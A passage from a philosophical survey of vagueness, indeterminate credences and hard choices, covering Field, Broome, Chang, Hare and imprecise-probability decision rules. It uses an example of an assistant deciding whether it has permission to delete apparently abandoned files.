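In version I, Field's numbers give all three options an expected value of 0, so the calculation is useless for choosing between them. For Delete, it is 0 × 10 + 0 × (−30) = 0. His model describes belief and doesn't include a new rule for choosing, so the assistant has to find one. Since the assistant is certain that one of the two columns applies, it could start from an option's lower payoff and add the possible gain, weighted by its confidence in the better column. Delete is then worth −30 + 0 × 40 = −30, Archive is worth −3, and Leave wins with 0.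 Or it could start from the higher payoff and subtract the possible loss, weighted by its confidence in the worse column. Delete is then worth 10 − 0 × 40 = 10, Archive is worth 7, and Delete wins. With ordinary credences the two methods always agree. For example, at a credence of 0.6 in the better column, both give −6 for Delete. When the credence in each column is 0, they rank the three options in opposite orders.

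The wording of an instruction causes the same trouble. If the owner wrote "avoid what is forbidden", the assistant has no confidence that deleting the files is forbidden, so the instruction doesn't stop it. If she wrote "do only what is permitted", the assistant has no confidence that deleting them is permitted, so it can't go ahead. Most people would treat these as the same instruction, since an act is permitted if and only if it isn't forbidden. It would be odd if whether the files were deleted depended on which wording she used.

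Williams's work on decisions considers several views about whether borderline claims are true, and the problem affects some of them. Williams argued that if such claims are neither true nor false (a truth-value gap), as Parfit suggested, we would have no confidence in them, so this view has the same difficulty as Field's. If borderline claims are instead both true and false (a truth-value glut), and the assistant is therefore fully confident of both "permitted" and "forbidden", the advice is reversed, so "avoid what is forbidden" stops the deletion and "do only what is permitted" allows it. If the claims are true to degree 0.5 and the assistant's credences match, they add up to 1 and both wordings give the same advice, so the trouble comes from credences that don't add up to 1.

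Credence 0 also seems wrong if the future is unsettled. Santorio and Williams point out that even if it is now indeterminate whether you will catch this afternoon's train, you could hardly plan your day if you had no confidence at all that you would. They add that the gap theorists they have asked usually resist giving indeterminate claims credence 0, although doing so fits neatly with the gap view. Zero is less obviously absurd for "abandoned", since nobody is waiting to see how it turns out.

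### A proof that leads to zero

Santorio and Williams reject Field's conclusion, but they prove that it follows from four premises that most people would accept. Let A be "this deletion is permitted". "Credence in B given A" means the credence that a rational person would have in B after learning only A.

| Premise | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Certainty | A rational person who is certain of A is certain that A is determinate. |
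| Identity | Credence in A given A is 1. |
| Bound | If credence in B given A is 1, then credence in B is at least as high as credence in A. |
| Closure | If a rational person who gives A some credence learns A, their new credences are rational too. |

The argument for Certainty is that someone who is certain that Frida is tall should accept a bet on it at any odds, and it would be strange to do that while doubting that she is determinately tall. The argument for Bound is that if learning A would make you certain of B, you should think B is true whenever A is.

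The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the assistant gives A some credence above 0, and imagine that it learns A. By Identity, its credence in A is now 1.
2. By Closure its new credences are rational, so Certainty applies to them. It must now be certain that A is determinate.
3. So its credence in "A is determinate" given A is 1. By Bound, its credence in "A is determinate" must have been at least as high as its credence in A before it learned anything.
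4. But in version I the assistant is certain that A is indeterminate, so its credence in "A is determinate" is 0. Its credence in A must therefore be 0 as well.

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.5 in A, the claim that deletion is permitted, and then learns that A is true. The usual formula for learning sets its new credence that A is determinate by dividing its old credence that A is both true and determinate, which is 0, by its old credence in A. The result is 0, so the assistant would be sure that A isn't determinate. This clashes with its certainty in A, which requires a credence of 1 that A is determinate.

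Measuring belief on a different scale doesn't avoid the problem. The proof assumes only that degrees of belief are ordered in some way, with a top and a bottom, and it would work with just three. Everyone therefore has to accept the conclusion or give up a premise. Field can accept the conclusion, since in his model people always believe A and "A is determinate" to the same degree. The premise Identity is very hard to deny, because A follows from A. The other three premises are more open to challenge.

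Certainty looks like the easiest premise to give up. In a row of roses that changes gradually from red to orange, you might be certain that one rose is red and still slightly doubt that it is determinately red. Santorio and Williams reply that a weaker premise gives nearly the same result. If being certain of A only requires you to be nearly certain that A is determinate, the proof shows that your credence in an indeterminate claim must be close to 0, which still rules out 0.5. They also try replacing "determinate" with "true on at least three quarters of the sharpenings". The proof then forces credence 0 in claims known to be true on between a quarter and three quarters of the sharpenings, such as the one about the design files, which is true on half.

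Defenders of middling credences can't easily give up Certainty, because their own views imply it. If credence in a claim is the share of sharpenings on which it is true, a credence of 1 requires the claim to be true on all of them, which is what being determinate means. Santorio and Williams note that Certainty also follows from Smith's account.

One could deny Closure by claiming that nobody can learn an indeterminate claim. Santorio and Williams report correspondence in which Michael Caie shows that, given standard probability theory, Certainty is equivalent to the thesis that everything a person can learn is perfectly determinate. On this view, the assistant can learn that somebody last opened the files 11 months ago, but it can't learn that they are abandoned. Andrew Bacon disagrees in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), arguing that what we learn from perception, reflection and testimony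 is inexact and may be vague. Everyday cases support him. If a colleague says that the files are "pretty old", the assistant seems to have learned something, even though "pretty old" is vague.

The remaining option is to let people learn vague claims but change the formula for learning them, so that Bound fails. Santorio and Williams think this is coherent, since Caie's result allows the usual formula to hold only for perfectly determinate claims, but they say it still needs a philosophical justification. Something similar happens with "must". You may be fairly confident that it is raining without being at all confident that it must be raining, but if you learn that it is raining, you become certain of both. A natural explanation is that when we learn something about the world, we also learn that we now know it. An epistemicist can say the same about "determinately", because for them the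 word describes what we are able to know. Other philosophers can't use this explanation, because they don't think determinacy has anything to do with our knowledge.

If we want the assistant to have a middling credence, changing the formula seems to have the fewest drawbacks. The expected-value calculation uses only the assistant's current credences, and most of what it is likely to learn about the folder concerns dates, for which the usual formula still works. The drawback is that when the owner says, "Those files are abandoned," the assistant needs another way to learn from her remark, and no one has yet explained what that should be.

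### One credence for each sharpening

On all the views so far, the assistant ought to have a single attitude. Williams's work on decisions suggests giving it a set of credences instead, one for each sharpening. On the six-month sharpening, anyone who has read the log should be certain that deletion is permitted, and on the 12-month sharpening, certain that it is forbidden. The set of credences in "permitted" is therefore {0, 1}.

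In version I, the set of credences should contain 0 and 1 but not the numbers between them. Each sharpening of "abandoned" answers the question completely for someone who knows the date, and the answer is always yes or no. A mixture of the six-month and 12-month sharpenings isn't another way of making "abandoned" exact, so it doesn't add a credence to the set. People who use sets of credences to represent thin evidence often do include the numbers in between. Field, for example, discusses a model of Isaac Levi's in which the set must be convex, meaning that if it contains two credences, it also contains every mixture of them. That makes sense when the evidence is thin. If the evidence about a coin leaves open a credence of 0.4 or 0.6 in heads, it would be strange to rule out 0.5.

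Archiving the files is best at credences between 0.3 and 0.9, but not at 0 or 1. If the assistant's set is {0, 1}, a rule that allows only options that are best at some credence in the set allows archiving only if the set is filled in to include the credences between them. In version M the set is {0.5, 0.8}, and archiving is best at both, so the rule allows it whether or not the set is filled in.

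On each sharpening, the credences in "permitted" and "forbidden" add up to 1, so the wording problem doesn't arise. But this view is incompatible with the Certainty premise, because on every sharpening the assistant is certain either that deletion is permitted or that it is forbidden, although it knows that neither is determinate. Someone persuaded by the betting argument will object that on the six-month sharpening the assistant should stake everything on being allowed to delete the files. A defender can reply that it is indeterminate whether the assistant should accept the bet, because on the 12-month sharpening it should refuse.

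Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, extends the idea to cover thin evidence and indeterminacy together. She uses a set of credences for determinate matters and a set of such sets for indeterminate ones, where each inner set is one acceptable way of making the person's attitude precise. Suppose the damaged log in version M supports a credence between 0.45 and 0.55 that the files are five years old, and still supports a credence of 0.3 that they are 11 months old. The credence that deletion is permitted is then between 0.45 and 0.55 if 11 months doesn't count as abandoned, and between 0.75 and 0.85 if it does. Each credence is a range because the evidence is thin, and there are two ranges because "abandoned" is vague. Bowen also thinks that no single attitude to an indeterminate claim is compulsory. She builds on Williams's argument that norms don't prescribe an attitude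 in such cases, but she still requires attitudes to obey the laws of probability.

On one view, having the set {0, 1} means that it is indeterminate what the assistant believes. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, defends a view of this kind about belief and knowledge, though not about numerical credences. He imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full. If you ask her whether it is at least 65 per cent full, "I don't know" is the right reply. If you ask whether it is pretty full, the same reply would mislead you, because you would think she couldn't see the glass well. Dorr concludes that ignorance isn't what stops her from answering yes or no to the second question.

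But if she definitely doesn't know whether the glass is pretty full, and it either is or isn't, then she seems to be ignorant of something after all. Dorr keeps the principle that the glass either is or isn't pretty full, so he denies that borderline claims are always unknown. On his view, it is indeterminate whether she knows that the glass is pretty full, and it is usually also indeterminate whether people believe such claims. He says that if asked whether he thought the glass was pretty full, he would be inclined to reply, "I do and I don't." Caie's *Belief and Indeterminacy* (2012) also defends the view that what someone believes can be indeterminate.

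Dorr doesn't think vagueness requires a new theory of decision. He imagines two perfect probabilistic reasoners, A and B, who communicate only by hooting or yelping. A hoots if a tree has a lot of fruit and yelps if it has little, and B adjusts his credences gradually because he can't be sure where A draws the line. Their signals are vague, but their own beliefs and choices fit standard decision theory. The assistant could likewise have precise credences about when people last opened the files, who will miss them and who will complain. If it cared only about these things, it could decide without any credence in "this deletion is permitted". But in the folder case it needs that credence, because it also cares about the wrong of acting without permission, which the −30 represents.

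A person can be a borderline believer even in a claim whose truth is settled. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that belief doesn't require certainty, and that no sharp threshold separates the credences that count as belief from those that don't. In one of her examples, a man slowly forgets the surname of a college neighbour, and for some years he can recall it only in the right circumstances. The threshold may also rise with the stakes. Someone who says she believes the bank will be open on Saturday may withdraw the claim if a friend's life depends on it, although her evidence hasn't changed.

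If the owner told the assistant to delete files only when it believes it has permission, her instruction would be vague even in version U. Whether the files have sat for 12 months has a definite answer, but an assistant with a credence of 0.8 that they have might be a borderline case of believing it. By the expected-value calculation, the assistant should archive the files at 0.8, whether or not it counts as believing that it has permission to delete them.

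## Comparing options when it is vague which is better

Someone choosing between the arts charity and the homeless charity has no fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of good. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, models the choice with a donation that would do either 20 units of good for the arts or 25 units of good for homeless people. To compare them, the donor multiplies the 20 by a weight between 0 and 1, and the 25 by 1 minus that weight. Weights of 0 and 1 are clearly wrong, but suppose every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. Each of these weights is then a sharpening of "better".

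| Weight on the arts | Arts gift | Slightly larger arts gift | Homeless gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

The homeless gift is better than the original arts gift at weights below 5/9 (about 0.56), and the arts gift is better at higher weights. Adding 1 point to the arts gift lowers the crossover to about 0.53, but the choice is still unsettled.

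### The small-improvement argument

The same pattern appears without any numbers in what philosophers call the small-improvement argument:

1. The arts gift is not better than the homeless gift.
2. The homeless gift is not better than the arts gift.
3. A slightly larger arts gift is better than the original arts gift.
4. The slightly larger arts gift is still not better than the homeless gift.
5. If the two original gifts were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By 3, the larger arts gift would then be better than the homeless gift, which contradicts 4.
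6. So the original gifts are not equally good, and by 1 and 2 neither is better.

*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) retells an example in which Ruth Chang makes the same point with drinks. The taste of a cup of tea may be neither better nor worse than the taste of a cup of coffee, and adding a little sugar to the tea doesn't change that. By contrast, four quarters and a dollar bill are worth the same, so adding a penny to either makes it worth more than the other.

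Tied expected values work like the quarters. If the original arts gift and the homeless gift both had an expected value of 12, the larger arts gift would have 13 and the donor should choose it. No other assignment of one number to each gift fits all four premises either. The larger arts gift must have a higher number than the original. If that number is no higher than the homeless gift's, the original arts gift must have a lower number than the homeless gift, which makes the homeless gift better and contradicts step 2.

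The donor could instead treat the correct weight as a fact they are uncertain about and spread their credence evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. The average weight is then 0.5, which gives the arts gift an expected value of 10 and the homeless gift 12.5. To get a tie, they would have to shift their credence until the average weight was 5/9, and then the larger arts gift would have the higher expected value. Neither result fits a donor who stays torn after the small improvement.

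This pattern can arise without a conflict of values, as the folder example shows. Suppose that archiving is impossible and deleting the files earns a bonus of 1 point in both columns. In version U, at a credence of 0.75, Delete and Leave are tied at 0 without the bonus, so the bonus makes Delete better. In version I, the bonus makes Delete worth 11 on some sharpenings and −29 on others, while Leave is still worth 0. It remains indeterminate which is better until the bonus exceeds 30.

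### Vague, incomparable or on a par

Philosophers have three main explanations of cases like the two charities, and a fourth has newer support.

| Explanation | Is the arts gift better? | How the gifts compare |
|---|---|---|
| It is vague which is better | Neither determinately true nor determinately false | On every sharpening, one is better or they are equal |
| The gifts are incomparable | False | No comparison holds between them |
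| The gifts are on a par | False | A fourth relation holds between them |
| Nobody knows which is better | True or false | One is better or they are equal |

Broome (1997) defends the first view in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*. On the weights above, this view implies that the small-improvement argument always has a false premise, though not always the same one. At a weight of 0.4 the homeless gift is better, so premise 2 is false. At 0.6 the arts gift is better, so premise 1 is false. At exactly 5/9 the gifts are equal, so the larger arts gift is better than the homeless gift and premise 4 is false. Each of these premises is true on some sharpenings, which may be why they all sound acceptable. Broome points out that "neither is better" can mean that it is false that either is better, or only that it is not true that either is better. The argument requires the first reading, which is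 stronger.

Constantinescu's *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011) calls the second explanation the standard one and credits Joseph Raz with its best-known form. Two things are incomparable in some respect if it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equal.

Chang agrees that all three claims are false, but she thinks that there is a fourth way for things to be comparable, which she calls parity. Unlike equality, parity can fail to carry over from one pair to the next. Sweetened tea is on a par with coffee, and coffee is on a par with plain tea, but sweetened tea is better than plain tea. (Someone who swapped sweetened tea for coffee and then coffee for plain tea would therefore lose by it.)

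Chang uses the chaining argument to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She starts with a sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart and improves him in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. If one tiny step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. This looks much like a sorites argument, in which each tiny step seems harmless but the conclusion may be false. Elson (2014) takes up that suspicion in *Heaps and Chains*. So the case for parity over incomparability is less secure than the case for saying that the three usual relations fail.

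The fourth explanation is that hard choices are hard because of ignorance. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, argues that ignorance explains the structure of hard choices better than rival explanations do. If you don't know which gift is better, you probably still won't know after one is slightly improved. But a defender of this explanation also has to say why the donor shouldn't do the expected-value calculation, which gave either an outright winner or a tie that a small improvement would break.

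### The collapsing principle

Broome offers an argument meant to rule out both incomparability and parity, at least for ordinary comparisons. It starts with what he calls a standard configuration, in which the homeless gift is fixed and the arts gifts range continuously from enormous to tiny. The enormous ones are better than the homeless gift, which is better than the tiny ones. The dispute is about the gifts in the middle.

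If the gifts are incomparable or on a par, there is a middle range in which it is false that the arts gift is better and also false that the homeless gift is better. Broome calls this hard indeterminacy, although both claims have a settled truth value. If it is instead vague which gift is better, each claim is neither true nor false, which he calls soft indeterminacy.

It seems possible to combine incomparability and vagueness. There could be a middle range where the gifts are incomparable, with edges where it is vague whether the arts gift is better or incomparable. Broome uses the special version of his collapsing principle to argue that this is impossible. Applied to "better", the principle is that, for any x and y, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

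The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a middle range, and its upper edge is vague. Then for some arts gifts near that edge, it is neither true nor false that they are better than the homeless gift.
2. It is false that the homeless gift is better than any of these, because that is already false of smaller arts gifts in the middle range.
3. So it is false that the homeless gift is better than they are, and not false that they are better than the homeless gift. By the collapsing principle, they are better.
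4. This contradicts step 1, so the upper edge can't be vague. The same reasoning applies to the lower edge.

Anyone who believes in a middle range of incomparability must therefore accept that it has sharp edges. If the upper edge is at £10,000, for example, an arts gift of £10,000 is not better than the homeless gift, but one of £10,001 is. If a comparison is vague at any point in the range, the proof rules out such a middle range. Broome finds undetectable sharp edges implausible for ordinary comparisons, including "better than", so he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

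That last step wouldn't persuade an epistemicist, who thinks undetectable edges are normal. Broome regretted writing the paper before Timothy Williamson's book on vagueness came out. He also concedes that his view has a sharp edge, at the point where "this arts gift is better" stops being true and becomes neither true nor false. He calls this paradoxical, but thinks it is not as bad as a sudden change from true to false.

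Broome supports the principle by saying that a slight asymmetry is enough to make one thing better, just as the slightest tip of the scales is enough to make one object heavier. He also imagines a prize for great Australians, a Canberra suburb named after the winner, which you must award to either Exe or Wye. You find it false that Wye was greater than Exe but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. If the two were equal you might toss a coin, but here it would be quite wrong to choose Wye. Broome thinks this could be so obvious only if Exe were in fact greater.

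In his general version, if it is more true that x is better than y than that y is better than x, then x is better than y. If we measure how true a claim is by the share of sharpenings on which it is true, only an even split could then leave it vague which option is better. In the charity example, the homeless gift is better on about 78 per cent of the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the arts gift on about 22 per cent, so the homeless gift would be better outright. Anyone who measures truth in this way, as some defenders of middling credences do, has to reject the general version or accept that most comparisons that seem vague are not.

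Broome avoids this result by denying that degrees of truth can always be ranked, as numbers can. Following Adam Morton, he argues that two claims can each be partly true without either being truer than the other. On his test, one claim is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true, and on at least one more. "The £9,000 arts gift is better than the homeless gift" is thus truer than the same claim about an £8,000 arts gift, as long as some sharpening makes the first claim true and the second false. But the test doesn't rank "The arts gift is better than the homeless gift" against "The homeless gift is better than the arts gift", because no sharpening makes both true.

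Broome admits that this has a drawback. Near the top of the range, it seems nearly true that the arts gift is better and nearly false that the homeless gift is better. If that were right, the first claim would be truer than the second, and the general version would imply that those gifts are not borderline after all, so he has to reject the intuition.

### Counterexamples and repairs

On the sharpenings account, the special version is a strong claim. It implies that if x is better than y on at least one sharpening, and y is better than x on none, then x is better than y on all of them. It is hard to see why being better on one sharpening should make x better on the rest.

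Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle yields a contradiction if anything is a borderline case. Suppose one batch of files in the folder is "more deletable" than another if and only if the first is abandoned and the second is not. The design files are borderline, while files that somebody edited this morning are determinately not abandoned. It is false that this morning's files are more deletable than the design files, but it is not false that the design files are more deletable than this morning's, because the design files are abandoned on some sharpenings. The special version therefore implies that the design files are more deletable, so they must be abandoned, which contradicts the assumption that they are borderline. The general version fails too, since a claim that is not false is truer than one that is false. Elson adds that if there are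 no borderline cases, the principle has nothing to apply to, so it is "either false or empty".

Broome could reply that "more deletable" isn't a genuine comparison. He doubts that "mucheavier", meaning more than a kilo heavier, is the comparative of any real predicate, because the only property involved is heaviness. By the same reasoning, "deletable" would just be another word for "abandoned". This reply would save the principle for natural comparisons, which are Broome's main interest.

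But the same problem can arise for "better". Suppose the assistant must delete one of the two batches, and the only thing that matters is whether it has permission. Deleting this morning's files is worth −30 on every sharpening. Deleting the design files is worth 10 on some sharpenings and −30 on the rest. It should plainly delete the design files, since the other choice is dominated, meaning it is no better on any sharpening and worse on at least one. Yet deleting the design files isn't determinately better, because on some sharpenings the two are equally bad.

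The prize argument has the same weakness. It may be obvious that Exe should get the suburb because giving it to Exe isn't a mistake on any sharpening, while giving it to Wye is a mistake on some. The collapsing principle is therefore much more plausible as a rule about what to choose than as a claim about what is better. Deleting the design files would be better on every sharpening if a borderline breach of an instruction were always less bad than a clear one. That could be true of some wrongs, but it would be a claim about those wrongs and wouldn't follow from the logic of "better".

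In *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), Carlson also finds the principle dubious and concludes that Broome's argument is unconvincing. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) try to repair the argument with a weaker principle designed to avoid the most common type of counterexample. A natural way to weaken the special version is to conclude only that x is at least as good as y. This gives the right result for the two batches of files, since deleting the design files is at least as good on every sharpening.

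Broome could still make most of his argument with the weaker principle. Suppose the vague upper edge of the middle range contains two arts gifts, one slightly larger than the other. By the weaker principle, the smaller one is at least as good as the homeless gift. The larger one is better than the smaller one, so it is better than the homeless gift, which means it isn't borderline. The edge can therefore contain at most one size of gift, so it is hardly vague.

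But a believer in incomparability can reject even the weaker principle. Suppose that on one sharpening the gifts are incomparable when the arts gift is between £4,000 and £8,000, and on another when it is between £5,000 and £9,000. An arts gift of £6,000 is then incomparable with the homeless gift on both sharpenings. One of £8,500 is better on the first and incomparable on the second, so it is not determinately at least as good. The range of incomparability then has vague edges, which Broome thought impossible. This is contradictory only if one already accepts a collapsing principle. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also disputes that vagueness excludes incomparability, and offers a formal model of value that allows both.

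So the case for Broome's view can't rest on the collapsing principle, in either its special or general version, though the view may still be correct. Constantinescu develops it further. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends it without the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these choices.

### Why not toss a coin?

Chang has a separate objection to the vagueness view. She argues that people may settle a merely borderline case arbitrarily, but that a hard choice leaves something further to decide. In an example that Williams quotes from her, Jack has to sort items into two piles, those that the word "bald" applies to and those that it doesn't. He comes to Herbert, who is borderline bald. Jack knows everything about Herbert's hair and has to put him in one pile or the other. Once he has done so, Chang thinks, nothing is left to puzzle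 over.

Someone who owes money to an acquaintance might be able to help their home village in an emergency only by defaulting on the debt. Even if repaying and helping are both permissible, the debtor can still wonder afterwards which consideration deserved more weight. Chang calls this question a resolutional remainder. If hard choices leave such a remainder and borderline cases never do, hard choices aren't borderline cases.

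Williams replies that the two examples differ mainly in their stakes, since nothing depends on which pile Herbert ends up in. For a fairer comparison, he goes back to Alpha, for whom it is indeterminate whether she will be Omega, the person who steps out of the machine. This time Alpha will receive some goods whatever happens, but she must choose whether Omega or a third person, Beta, does forced labour in return. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, Omega ought to do the labour, because she gets the goods. If Alpha is somebody else, Beta ought to do it, because his burden is lighter. It is vague which she ought to choose, but tossing a coin seems callous, and she could reasonably go on worrying about her choice.

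This case also has the small-improvement pattern. Shortening Beta's labour from a day to 23 hours would make choosing him slightly less bad, but it would still be indeterminate whom Alpha ought to choose.

Williams also explains why the worry persists. Suppose two people face Alpha's choice, and one acts as if Alpha is Omega while the other acts as if she is not. By acting this way, each commits to a judgement on whether she is, so each must think the other acted wrongly. But both used the same method, a groundless judgement call, and each must admit that it sometimes gives the wrong answer. That gives both of them a reason to keep reopening the question. Two people who pick different bales of hay, when both bales are equally good, have no such disagreement.

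The explanation depends on the claim that acting on one side of a borderline question commits a person to believing that side. One could deny this, since Alpha might act and still say that she has no idea whether she and Omega are the same person. Williams answers that Alpha's later choices must fit the first, so she will behave exactly like someone who holds the belief.

Chang's claim was also limited, as Williams notes, to accounts that locate vagueness in language. She left open whether some other kind of indeterminacy could leave a remainder, and personal identity may involve another kind. But high stakes seem to matter even when only a word is vague. Suppose a council may demolish abandoned houses, and someone's childhood home is a borderline case. Deciding by coin toss would seem outrageous, even though everyone knows the house's history and the only open question is whether "abandoned"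 applies. Chang's contrast is therefore weak evidence against the vagueness view, though it does count against assuming that an arbitrary choice is always acceptable in borderline cases.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) adds ordinary chance to a hard comparison. A fair coin has decided which of two prizes, A and B, goes into which of two boxes. You have no preference between the prizes, and an extra dollar with either wouldn't give you one. Hare says this lack of preference can be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence". You don't know how the coin landed, but you can see somebody put a dollar into the left-hand box. Hare asks whether you are required to take that box.

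There is a strong argument that you are. Suppose a dollar is always worth 1. On one sharpening, A is worth 8 and B is worth 15, and on another, A is worth 12 and B is worth 10.

| | A worth 8, B worth 15 | A worth 12, B worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Box with the dollar | ½ × 9 + ½ × 16 = 12.5 | ½ × 13 + ½ × 11 = 12 |
| Other box | ½ × 8 + ½ × 15 = 11.5 | ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11 |

On every sharpening, the box with the dollar is better by exactly the value of a dollar. If the prizes are worth a and b dollars, the other box has an expected value of (a + b)/2 and the box with the dollar has (a + b)/2 + 1. Which prize is worth more makes no difference to the comparison, because each box has the same chance of holding each prize.

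The opposing argument is based on what the boxes contain. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between A with a dollar and B. If it landed tails, you are choosing between B with a dollar and A. Either way, you have no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so it seems that you may take either.

Schoenfield accepts the opposing argument, assuming that the prizes are on a par. In her version, a donor has a large sum in cash for either a meals programme or an arts programme. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and the donor could give him a lift. Every admissible way of scoring the outcomes gives going east a higher expected value, but Schoenfield holds that the donor may go either way.

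Her argument relies on a principle she calls Link: when only value matters, if you are rationally certain that neither of two options will bring about greater value than the other, you are not required to choose one over the other. She thinks that expected value matters only because it helps us get what is valuable. If you know that neither kale nor spinach will make you healthier than the other, a doctor who insists on one of them isn't serving your health. In her view, a theory that requires going east would similarly make a fetish of expected value.

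Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the dollar, even for people whose preferences really have gaps. They consider the argument that you may defer to your fully informed self, who would not prefer the box with the dollar. Such deference can't be right for every attitude. Suppose one bet pays A plus a dollar on heads and A on tails, and another bet pays the reverse. Once you know how the coin landed, you will prefer one of the bets, but beforehand you should be indifferent between them. So anyone who appeals to deference needs to explain why you may adopt your informed self's lack of preference when you shouldn't adopt your informed self's lack of indifference.

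They then ask what it would mean to care only about final outcomes. One might treat a state as neutral whenever you have no preference between the outcomes in it, and prefer whichever option does better in the remaining states. But this rule leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and A+ is A with a small bonus. You have no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B.

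| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Option 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Option 3 | B | A | A+ |

Option 1 is better than Option 2 in state 1, and the other two states are neutral between them. In the same way, Option 2 is better than Option 3 in state 2, and Option 3 is better than Option 1 in state 3. You would therefore prefer Option 1 to Option 2, Option 2 to Option 3, and Option 3 to Option 1, which is irrational.

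Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking at the considerations that make the outcomes good. Suppose the prizes are careers as a lawyer and a poet, and the extra dollar is part of the salary. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. Each box has the same chance of containing each career, so fulfilment favours neither box, and money favours the box with the dollar. Taken together, the two things you care about favour that box, although you wouldn't prefer its contents if you could see inside both boxes.

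The same pattern appears in examples without coins and boxes. You might have to choose between a job that offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five days. On average, the gamble offers $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. If you value money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, you would presumably prefer the sure offer, even if you didn't prefer it to either outcome of the gamble.

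Their main argument adds a third box, which holds the same prize as the box with the dollar, but no dollar. The box with the dollar is better than the third box however the coin landed. The third box and the original box without the dollar each give an even chance of A or B, with the prizes for heads and tails reversed. If you are indifferent between those two, you must prefer the box with the dollar to the original box without it.

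Schoenfield's side would deny the indifference, so Francis and Gustafsson argue for it separately. If a fair coin decides whether you get an apple or poison, you shouldn't care whether the apple comes on heads or on tails, and the same goes for an orange and poison. They prove that you then also shouldn't care which side of the coin brings the apple and which the orange, provided that your preferences are transitive and you ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Some philosophers reject the second requirement, but denying that heads and tails are interchangeable even for apples and poison would undermine nearly all reasoning with chances.

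*Hard Choices Made Harder* treats Hare's puzzle as part of a wider problem. It argues that several constraints on choosing under ambivalence are each plausible, but no decision theory can satisfy all of them. Anyone who takes the dollar, or who insists that either box is fine, should therefore expect to give up at least one plausible constraint.

The vagueness view makes the choice between the boxes easier. Link applies only if you are certain that neither box will turn out better. On a sharpening where A is worth 8 and B is worth 15, one box contains the better prize, and there is an even chance that it is the box with the dollar. On a sharpening where the prizes differ by less than a dollar, the box with the dollar is certain to be better. So there is no sharpening on which you can be certain that neither box is better, and Link does not permit you to take the box without the dollar. Williams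 accepts this consequence for his own model, and denies that improvements of this kind leave hard choices unaffected. If it is merely vague which charity is better, the donor with the cash should drive east and offer the man a lift.

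## Decision rules for options that are best on some readings only

A choice is easy when one option is better on every sharpening, as with the box containing the dollar. Version I of the folder case is harder because Delete is best on the sharpenings that permit deletion, Leave is best on the others, and Archive is second-best on all of them. An assistant whose set of credences in "this deletion is permitted" is {0, 1} needs a rule for choosing among the three.

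Decision theorists have proposed many such rules, mostly for people with thin evidence. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) surveys them and lists properties that distinguish them. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) names Adam Elga, Roger White and Cian Dorr among those who think that no plausible rule exists, and that people therefore shouldn't hold imprecise credences. That advice doesn't help much in version I. Someone with thin evidence can perhaps settle on a single credence, such as 0.4, but if "abandoned" has several admissible meanings, the assistant can get a single credence only by picking a definition or by adopting a number that no definition supports.

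### Seven rules and one table

| Rule | It allows an option if | Version I |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | the option is best at one or more credences in the set | Delete or Leave |
| Maximality | no single alternative is better at every credence in the set | Any of the three |
| Interval dominance | no alternative's worst value is above the option's best value | Any of the three |
| Worst case | its lowest value is the highest on offer (−30, −3 and 0) | Leave |
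| Best case | its highest value is the highest on offer (10, 7 and 0) | Delete |
| Least regret | its largest regret is the smallest on offer (30, 3 and 10) | Archive |
| Equal weights | its average value is the highest on offer (−10, 2 and 0) | Archive |

The numbers in brackets are for Delete, Archive and Leave, in that order. An option's regret in a column is how far it falls short of the best option there. Archive falls 3 short of Delete if deletion is permitted, and 3 short of Leave if deletion is forbidden.

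Each of the three options is therefore the only choice under some rule. The rules differ much less in version M, where the log is damaged and the set is {0.5, 0.8}. Archive is best at both credences, by 12 points at 0.5 and by 3 at 0.8, and six of the seven rules allow nothing else. Interval dominance also allows Delete, because Delete is worth 2 at a credence of 0.8 and Archive is worth only 2 at 0.5. This seems to be the wrong comparison, because the two values belong to different credences.

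The worst-case rule, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, has a clearer rationale. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes it as the best one can do in a game against nature if nature picks the probabilities to hurt the player. The rule could suit an assistant whose work goes to a hostile auditor who will choose the harshest definition of "abandoned" afterwards, but most owners aren't like that. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) repeats Peter Walley's criticism that the rule is too conservative. For example, it would pick Leave even if archiving were worth 1,000 points when deletion is permitted and still −3 when it is not.

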